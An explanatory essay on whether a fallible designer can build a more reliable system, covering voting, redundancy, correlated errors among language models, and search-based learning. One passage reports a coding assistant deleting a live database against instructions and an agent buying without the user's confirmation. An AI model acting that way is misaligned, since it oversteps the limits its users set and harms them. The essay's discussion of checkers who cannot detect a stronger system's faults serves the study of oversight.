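# Can a fallible designer build a system more reliable than itself, and how would anyone check?

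## What it means to be more reliable than one's maker

People who build things make mistakes, and they often want what they build to make fewer. Whether a fallible builder can do this, and how anyone would know, is a question in philosophy, engineering and computer science. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical, because companies now let AI systems change software and manage databases on their own, and the people responsible may soon have to judge work that they cannot follow. Discussions of the problem involve three roles: the *designer*, who builds the system; the *system* itself; and the *checker*, the person or program that judges whether the system works. One party can fill two roles, as when a programmer tests her own code.

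### The case for "no"

One old argument holds that a cause cannot give what it lacks. René Descartes used this principle in 1641 as a step towards proving that God exists. In Jonathan Bennett's English version of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (2004), Descartes argues that the total cause of a thing must contain "at least as much reality as does the effect", so the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. His example is heat, which can arise in a cold object only from something of at least the same order of perfection as heat. If reliability is a perfection in this sense, a designer who errs once in twenty tries cannot make a system that errs once in a thousand.

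Descartes himself applied the principle to machines. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Caterus, Descartes and Mersenne, English edition 2006), he considers a person who has the idea of a very intricate machine. He argues that the intricacy must have a source, so the person has either seen such a machine, learned a great deal of mechanics, or has a mind subtle enough to invent it. Marin Mersenne and his fellow objectors offered the counter-example of flies, which they believed were produced by sun, rain and earth, although none of these is alive. Descartes answered that if a fly has some perfection that sun, rain and earth lack, then they are not its adequate cause, and it got that perfection from elsewhere.

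This answer preserves Descartes's principle, but the principle no longer rules out a system more reliable than its designer. It restricts a system's total cause, and the designer is only part of that. A pocket calculator also depends on the people who worked out the rules of arithmetic, the physics of its circuits, and the factory tests that weeded out faulty chips. The designer may well be less reliable than the calculator, so long as something else makes up the difference. The principle still supports a fair demand that anyone who claims a system is more reliable than its designer should be able to identify the source of the extra reliability.

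A second argument concerns the instructions a machine is given. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the engine could not originate anything, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." This might seem to limit how good a machine can be, and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby later raised the same doubt about whether a chess-playing machine could outplay its designer.

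The pocket calculator shows that a system can be more reliable than its designer. The designer knows how to do long multiplication by multiplying digit by digit, carrying and adding, but sometimes drops a carry or miscopies a digit when working by hand. The circuit follows the same rule without getting tired. The designer had to know the rule to build the circuit, but didn't have to be good at applying it a million times in a row. Turing (1950), answering Lovelace, attributed the opposite view to the false assumption that a mind which holds a fact sees all its consequences at once. A person can know how to multiply, for example, without knowing the product of 7,919 and 6,841.

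Ada Lovelace denied that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate anything, but she expected it to be more accurate than people. As evidence, she cited a published list of about 295 coefficients describing the moon's motion, as three astronomers had calculated them. Fourteen differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She allowed that some of the disagreement might come from the observations, but she thought errors in calculation were the more common source, and that the engine would "entirely obviate" them.

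Her notes also explain the mechanism. To eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations, a person repeats one short group of operations (multiply, multiply, subtract) 330 times. The engine needs only three punched cards, which it reuses. Suppose a person makes a mistake in one repetition in a hundred and mispunches one card in a hundred. The chance of doing all 330 repetitions correctly by hand is 0.99 to the power 330, or under 4%. The chance of punching all three cards correctly is 97%. The same person is far more likely to succeed by punching the cards than by doing the calculation, because there are fewer steps to get wrong.

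Tireless execution has two limits. First, the instructions may be wrong. Lovelace granted that even with a faultless mechanism "the cards may give it wrong orders", and a wrong card spoils all 330 repetitions in the same way. Second, somebody has to know the rule. Nobody can write down a complete procedure for telling whether a translation is faithful or a legal argument is sound, so for such tasks the designer must find the extra reliability elsewhere.

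### Reliable at what, and for how long

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is wanted over a stated range of tasks or length of use. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They add that the evidence is no longer valid when the model, the instructions or the connected tools change in ways that matter.

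A system that is reliable on a single task may be unreliable over many. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each task, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a right answer as a failure of reasoning if the system reached it by an invalid route, and they count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. An examiner who marked only final answers would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

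"More reliable" may mean fewer errors on average, fewer grave errors, or no errors in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a designer and a system each handle the same 1,000 cases, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are of a kind new to both.

| | Designer | System |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 900 familiar cases | 36 | 9 |
| Errors in 100 unfamiliar cases | 8 | 20 |
| All errors | 44 | 29 |
| Grave errors among them | 2 | 5 |

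The system is better on average, with 29 errors to the designer's 44, but the designer is better on grave errors. Neither passes the test of making no errors in unfamiliar cases, though the designer comes closer.

Whether to choose the designer or the system depends on facts outside the table. If one grave error does more damage than six ordinary ones, the designer causes less harm in total. The averages also depend on the mix of cases, and once unfamiliar cases make up more than a fifth of the work, the designer does better on average too. A company could measure the system accurately on last year's cases, find it better than the designer, and then use it in a year when unfamiliar cases are common enough that the designer would do better.

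Engineers in dangerous industries treat grave errors separately for this reason. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies the same practice to AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as give answers. It leaves safety violations out of its overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a respectable average.

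### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A *random error* varies independently from one case or judgement to the next. Failing to carry a digit in a sum is usually a random error. A *systematic error* goes in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur, as happens with a mistaken belief about how to round or a wrongly punched card.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but does not remove a constant bias. Suppose a sack weighs exactly 1,000 grams and a scale's readings scatter around that weight with a standard deviation of 10 grams. If the sack is weighed 100 times, the high and low readings largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1 gram. If the scale also reads 5 grams too high, every reading includes the same 5 grams, so the average does too.

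With a bias *b*, a spread *s* and *n* readings, the typical error of the average (the root of its mean square) is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). That gives 11.2 grams for one reading, 5.1 for 100 and 5.0 for 10,000. The first 100 readings more than halve the error, but the next 9,900 reduce it by only about 0.1 grams. The average of 100 readings will nearly always fall between 1,003 and 1,007 grams, so someone who judged the scale by how well repeated averages agree would be confident of the wrong figure.

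Weighing a standard weight of known mass can expose the scale's bias, but repeated weighings of an unknown object cannot. The known mass serves as *ground truth*, the right answer known independently of the system and the checker. A scale from another workshop might also help if its maker did not repeat the mistake. When two systems or judges are wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

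The same distinction applies to AI agents with equal average scores. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If two agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times, one might always succeed at the same 80 and fail at the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success at every task. Both are 80% accurate. The consistency measure in their paper averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36.

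Which of the two is better depends on what the user can do about the failures. Someone who knows the 20 bad tasks can keep the first agent away from them. Someone who can run an agent several times and compare the results would do better with the second, because its mistakes vary. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 for consistency, so consistency has to be read alongside accuracy. This matters for interpreting the paper's main finding, from 15 models on two benchmarks, that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its overall score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results. An agent whose success rate rose while that score did not change became more reliable in the plain sense that it more often did what was wanted, but its remaining failures were no easier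 to foresee or contain.

### Competence and aim

A system can also fail by doing the wrong task well. *Competence* is how well a system does a task, and *aim* is whether that task is the intended one. A calculator multiplies correctly even when its user mistakenly enters the price before tax instead of the price after tax.

Turing distinguished two kinds of machine mistake. In an "error of functioning", a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave in ways its designer did not intend. In an "error of conclusion", the machine works as designed but produces a false statement. A machine can have a wrong aim without making either mistake. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both systems completed the action.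 Pan and colleagues likewise class unauthorised actions separately from wrong predictions and broken software, and recommend different remedies for them, namely limited permissions and independent controls that the agent cannot waive.

A reliable system needs both the right aim and the competence to achieve it, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. If a system pursues the wanted task in 90 cases out of 100 and completes 99% of what it pursues, it does what is wanted about 89% of the time. Perfect competence would raise that only to 90%. In the other ten cases, greater competence may do harm, because the system gets further with a task nobody asked for.

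### Finding an answer and recognising one

Producing a right answer and recognising one are different abilities, and one can take much less work than the other. A person who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. Confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. In other tasks, checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who accepts it. The procedure may contain nothing that looks wrong, so the technician would have to know the newer one already to recognise the error.

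Building a reliable system and checking that it is reliable take different abilities, so how a system becomes more reliable than its designer is a separate question from how anyone knows that it has. A system may be reliable even if nobody can show it, and an unreliable one may pass every check its designer can think of.

Checking a system gets harder as the system improves. Suppose a checker redoes the work and compares results, and she errs in 5% of cases, independently of the system. This works well if the system errs in 20% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, there are about 230 where only one of the two is wrong, and the system is wrong in 190 of those. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, there are about 59 such disagreements, and the checker is wrong in roughly 50 of them. If she always trusted her own result, she would replace about five right answers for every wrong one she corrected.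 Rechecking the disputed cases helps if her mistakes were slips, but not if they came from a false belief.

That calculation assumes she can do the work herself. When the system's ability exceeds hers by enough, she cannot redo the work and has to judge the answer by what she can recognise. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which she can recognise 90, and the designer repairs every fault she reports. She cannot recognise the ten that remain, so when she inspects the system again she will find nothing wrong with it.

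## Combining unreliable parts by voting

Someone who errs one time in ten can ask two colleagues to do the same job and take the answer that at least two of the three give. The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives conditions under which this helps when there are two possible answers, one of them right. If each member of a group is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then a majority of three or any larger odd number is more likely to be right than any one member. The majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

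Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 0.729, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The error rate falls from 10% with one judge to 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five, although none of the judges has improved, because independent mistakes seldom fall on the same case.

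The theorem also implies that voting reduces accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further.

### When the vote counter can fail

Condorcet's calculation assumes that somebody counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures he published in 1956. He studied machines built from simple parts, any of which can fail, and treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident. One of these parts, the majority organ, has three inputs, each on or off, and its output should match at least two of them.

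The effect of a faulty majority organ takes a few lines to work out. Let each input be wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and let the organ give the opposite of the true majority with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the inputs mislead a working organ, or if the organ fails when most of its inputs are right. Adding the two cases gives

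output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output error is 0.037. If three such groups feed another organ of the same quality, the error falls to 0.014, and a third round brings it to 0.011. With further rounds, it settles at about 0.0103. The second term in the formula is never negative when ε is below one half, so the output error can't fall below ε, the last organ's own error rate.

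If the voting organ's own error rate, ε, is too high, voting destroys information. Let *x* be the amount by which the error rate of the inputs is below one half, so that *x* = 0 is a coin toss. One round of voting changes *x* to (1 − 2ε)(1.5*x* − 2*x*³). When *x* is small, the cubed term is negligible and each round multiplies *x* by about 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 only if ε is less than one sixth. Above that threshold, every round moves the error rate closer to one half, however good the original inputs were. Below it, repeated voting settles at a stable error rate, which may be no lower than that of the original inputs. With ε = 0.1, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 12% of the time, and further rounds raise the error rate to about 15%.

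The scheme also needs many parts. Three rounds take 27 copies of the original part and 13 majority organs, and each further round triples the number of copies. Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of lines and reads it as on if nearly all of them are on. Extra organs along the way restore a bundle when its lines start to differ.

A designer who uses voting should therefore make the last part, which counts the votes, the most dependable. This is often easy, because comparing three numbers takes far less skill than calculating them. It's harder when the answers are essays or computer programs, since two correct ones may look different and the counter needs judgement to decide whether they agree.

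### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

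MAKER uses the model to generate one move at a time. Each call supplies the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. If the right answer gets each vote with probability *p*, independently, it wins with probability

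*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

The reason is that every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the odds of the right answer winning are *p*ᵏ to (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

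Suppose *p* is 0.99. With a single call per step, the first error would be expected after about 100 moves. With *k* = 3, the chance of error at each step falls to about one in a million, but there are just over a million steps, so the chance of finishing without an error is only about 34%. With *k* = 4, that chance rises to about 99%, while the average number of calls per step rises only from about three to about four. In general, the margin *k* needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

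These figures depend on voting after every move. If each call covered 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 attempts. A vote would hardly ever include two correct answers, and Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that the solution would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with *k* = 3. Its error rate was lower than in the example above, on the order of one in 1,000 when its answers were short. MAKER threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because earlier trials had linked both to reasoning errors. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Three votes settled most steps, but one step took 18 rounds.

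Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a long plan, which they supplied. As with Lovelace's punched cards, the method reduced errors in following the instructions but could not have corrected the instructions themselves. They also report promising early trials in which models split up the task as well, in this case multiplying large numbers, but the million-step result doesn't depend on those trials.

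MAKER also needs the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. The right move then wins the vote only 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and less than 2% of the time with *k* = 10, so a larger margin makes failure more likely. One such step among a million would probably ruin the solution.

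### Programs that fail together

Engineers applied voting to software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs from the same *specification*, the written statement of what the system should do. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

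*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

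Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and all succeeded on more than 99%. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, independent failures would have produced such a case in fewer than one in 5,000 experiments of this size. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that their results reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

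Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. People working separately may therefore mishandle the same unusual input, and a vote gives no protection if most of the programs do so. However, Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed from the reference, so programs that failed together had not necessarily produced the same wrong output. If their outputs differ, a voter may find no majority and can at least raise an alarm.

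The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. The experiment gave a single task to students, so it can't settle how often professional teams would fail together, but it does show that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care and allow for shared errors when they estimate its reliability. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults behind these shared failures.

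Some safety systems run two versions of a program to detect errors rather than outvote them. In the flap controls of the Airbus A310, two programs run on different processors, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair that turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Comparing outputs helps when there is a safe fallback, but it can't detect an error if both programs make the same mistake.

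N-version programming remained a specialist technique partly because of its cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are now experimenting with generating many versions of a program from the same specification. Whether this improves reliability depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

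### The error that more voters cannot remove

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how well a committee can do when its members share some of their errors. In the basic version of their model, each member judges a case by a score with two components. One is common to all members, as when a misleading phrase affects everybody, and the other varies independently between members. A member errs when the score passes a cutoff, set so that each member is right with probability *p*. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the common component.

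In a very large committee the individual components cancel out, but the common component stays. The majority then errs whenever the common component alone is big enough to pass the cutoff. The probability of this is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842 and √ρ is 0.762. The ratio is 1.105, and Φ(−1.105) is about 0.13. An infinite number of voters would therefore reduce the error rate from 20% only to about 13%. Three independent voters of the same accuracy would do better, with an error rate of 10.4%.

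| Correlation ρ | Lowest error, members 80% accurate | Lowest error, members 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.58 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.84 | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

This floor corresponds to the error in the scale that reads 5 grams too high. The same reasoning applies to a model that learns to give the most common answer among its human teachers, and to a set of safety tests that all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

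To find realistic values of ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected items in four sets with known answers: factual claims paired with evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions about common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, three of those times with a setting that adds randomness to its output.

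Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated samples from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so asking the same model three times and taking the majority barely improved the results. These estimates leave out some pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes don't contain enough information to estimate a correlation. They also come from four yes-or-no tasks and could differ on other tasks.

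A committee can require unanimous approval instead of a simple majority. This lowers the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that a checker passes as right, but the committee also rejects more right answers. Correlation weakens this protection too. Five checkers that each pass a quarter of wrong answers will all pass only about one wrong answer in 1,000 if their judgements are independent, but still a quarter if their judgements are perfectly correlated.

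Li and Hai found that choosing the number of approvals required according to the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake cut the average loss by about 16% compared with majority voting. Most of that reduction came from accounting for the relative harm, and just under a fifth came from adding the measured correlations. An organisation that already has a panel of models may therefore gain more from changing the number of approvals it requires than from enlarging the panel.

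### Mistakes that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

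Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows that models tend to fail in the same way, not how often they fail on the same questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured both kinds of overlap and adjusted for accuracy, because two good models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would be both right or both wrong on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed figure were 94%, the overlap score would be 0.67, because 94% is 12 of the 18 percentage points between chance and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' measure refines this by counting different wrong answers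 as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives each option.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models. In their preliminary analysis, harder questions explained little of this trend, and they found signs that switching to a different model architecture might not reverse it.

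The trend limits how much a committee gains from better members. Suppose the members improve from 80% to 90% accuracy while the correlation between them rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Each member's error rate halves, from 20% to 10%, but by Li and Hai's formula, the lowest error rate a large committee can reach falls only from about 9% to about 8%.

Shared errors have a large effect on voting among newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, lower than four of the individual models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

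Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is right for someone who already knows which model is best. Voting does help someone who doesn't know, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above the average model's 75% or so. If 15 models with the same individual accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so shared errors, rather than the weak models, removed most of the gain that voting could have brought.

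The same benchmark is a misleading guide to how much knowledge a better method of combining answers could recover. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. At least one of the actual models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so this result does not support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers. Some of the shared failures also came from flaws in the test. Two of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

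### Why repeated sampling worked for MAKER

Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model contained nearly identical errors, yet MAKER succeeded by repeatedly sampling one small model. The results differ because the models made different kinds of mistakes. As the number of samples grows, a vote among them settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't correct a wrong answer that is also the model's most common one.

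Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts at each task improves only one of the two agents with 80% average accuracy. The agent whose failures vary rises to 89.6% with three attempts per task and 99.9% with 21. The agent that always fails the same 20 tasks stays at 80% in both cases.

In the Towers of Hanoi, gpt-4.1-mini resembled the second agent. It was given the strategy at every step and sometimes slipped in applying it. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. A model that judges whether a program is correct, or which authority has jurisdiction under Colombian law, is more like the first agent. If it misunderstands the program or has never learned the law, it will probably make the same mistake when asked again.

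Even on the puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. With independent errors, they would have expected no more than one or two such steps in the whole run, but they found many more when they kept the long answers and repaired the badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors. For harder cases, they suggest rewording the request between votes so that a quirk of one phrasing doesn't affect every sample, though rewording can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

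A vote also ignores the reasoning behind the answers, which may show that the minority is right. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the points where the reasoning of several AI agents diverges. Another model then compares the next few steps on each side and chooses between them. With small models, this method was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority of agents had it, which a majority vote would always get wrong.

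A model that judged the agents' complete answers did about as well as majority voting. Yang and colleagues instead had the judge consider only the point where the agents disagreed, and trained it on examples with known answers so that it would not just side with the larger group. Their method can recover a right answer that a majority vote would reject, if some agent has found it and the judge can recognise the better argument.

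## Letting a test choose among trial solutions

If a test can identify right answers, one success in a thousand tries is enough. For example, someone could factor 8,051 by guessing pairs of numbers until one pair multiplied to give it. A majority vote, by contrast, can find the right answer only if enough of the voters give it.

### Random moves and a reliable test

W. Ross Ashby used this idea to argue that a chess machine could outplay its designer. In his scheme, the machine takes its moves from a random source, keeps those that win and discards those that lose. The designer has to build in the rules and a way to tell a win from a loss, but doesn't have to play well. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists two versions of the argument from 1952, an article in a philosophy journal and a talk at a Macy conference on cybernetics.

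In the recorded discussion of the talk, the engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well. A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits supports their point. It has 1,000 combinations, and trying them in order takes about 500 attempts on average, while guessing at random, with repeats, takes about 1,000. Either way, all the information about the right combination comes from the lock, which opens only for that one.

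Ashby's conclusion holds despite the objections, because the gain came from the test rather than the noise. Randomness is still useful when there are too many possibilities to try them all. A designer who chooses which moves the machine tries may leave out good ones that look absurd to her, but a random source will sometimes produce them.

The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, draws a similar lesson from the 1952 article. It attributes the machine's design jointly to its builder and the environment that sends it information. This also satisfies Descartes's demand for an adequate cause, because the extra skill comes from the results of the games.

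### Selecting more than the designer could

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), which the same chapter reprints, Ashby argued that the hard part is selecting answers, since producing them is easy. He estimated that the molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out any given equation of 13 symbols more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child might also write a true equation, but would just as readily write a false one. As the child learns mathematics, they stop writing the false ones.

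Ashby then argued that a designer can make a small selection that sets a much larger one going. He compared this to a stoker who uses a little energy to shovel coal into a furnace and keeps a whole factory running on the energy from the burning coal. A critic might object that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, so it can do no more than the designer. Ashby likened this objection to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could give out more work than a man put in.

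Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green has made a one-bit selection. His secretary then also selects Green, by finding his number among 50,000 in the directory. This is a selection of 15.6 bits, because it rules out far more alternatives.

Ashby had already built a machine that worked this way, called the homeostat. It had four interacting boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the centre, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles were stable. Ashby had specified what counted as stable without working out which combinations would achieve it.

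Bits measure how much a selection narrows the field, not whether the result is correct. If the directory has a misprint, the secretary still makes a 15.6-bit selection but reaches the wrong person. So if the test a machine applies is wrong, the machine can be much more selective than its designer without being more reliable.

The search may also take too long. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each of which could take 100 values. Testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. If a test could judge each component separately, 100,000 trials would be enough, which would take a little over a day at one trial a second. MAKER saved trials in the same way, by settling each move in the Towers of Hanoi before going on to the next.

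Ashby's chess example exaggerates the difficulty. He supposed that each side had ten men with about six moves each, and put the number of choices at each step at 6¹⁰, which is the number of ways to move all ten men at once. A player moves only one, so there are about 60 choices, and about 13 million ways for both sides to play two moves each. At a million a second, a machine could run through them in 13 seconds, whereas Ashby's figure came to nearly a billion billion years. The machine would still need some way to judge the positions it reached, because four moves seldom finish a game.

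### The checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, dealt with that problem in checkers (draughts). His program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, and the program learned most of the weights. It could learn to play better than he did in 8 to 10 hours of play.

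The program beat its author, but in 1965 it lost all four games it played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman. The mathematician Norbert Wiener noted that such learning programs were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used the same strategy at every stage. They could adjust their existing weights but couldn't add a distinction that their programmers had left out.

Even so, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took these programs as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought this made them dangerous as well as useful. A machine that learned to fight a war by playing war games might win by the rules of the games and destroy its own country, if those rules differed from what the country wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold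 bottles. He also warned that machines might act too fast for people to understand what was happening in time to stop them.

Samuel rejected this in a reply published in *Science* the same year. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as saying that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified. Commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still disagreed with him, calling his later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

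Samuel's program supports each of them on a different point. Wiener was right about competence, because the weights that made the program better than Samuel came from the games, not from him. Samuel was right about aim. He had set the program to favor having more pieces than the opponent, and he observed that reversing the sign of this one term would make it play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would then only make the program better at losing them.

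This example also counts against Samuel's confidence. If the programmer got that term wrong, learning would just as readily make the program better at a game nobody wanted. Samuel said tests could have determined the sign if he had not known it. But those tests would have needed a more basic standard, such as who won, and the programmer would have had to get that right.

### Games and problems that supply their own test

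In 2017 Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with random play and used no records of human games. For each move, a neural network suggested candidates and estimated which side would win. A search then explored how the game might continue and usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner, which made the next search stronger.

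After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The rules of Go are an almost perfect test of who has won a game, but the result is a much weaker test of each move, since a player can make a bad move and still win. Over millions of games, errors in judging moves tend to average out, but a weakness that neither side can exploit does not, because the same network plays both sides.

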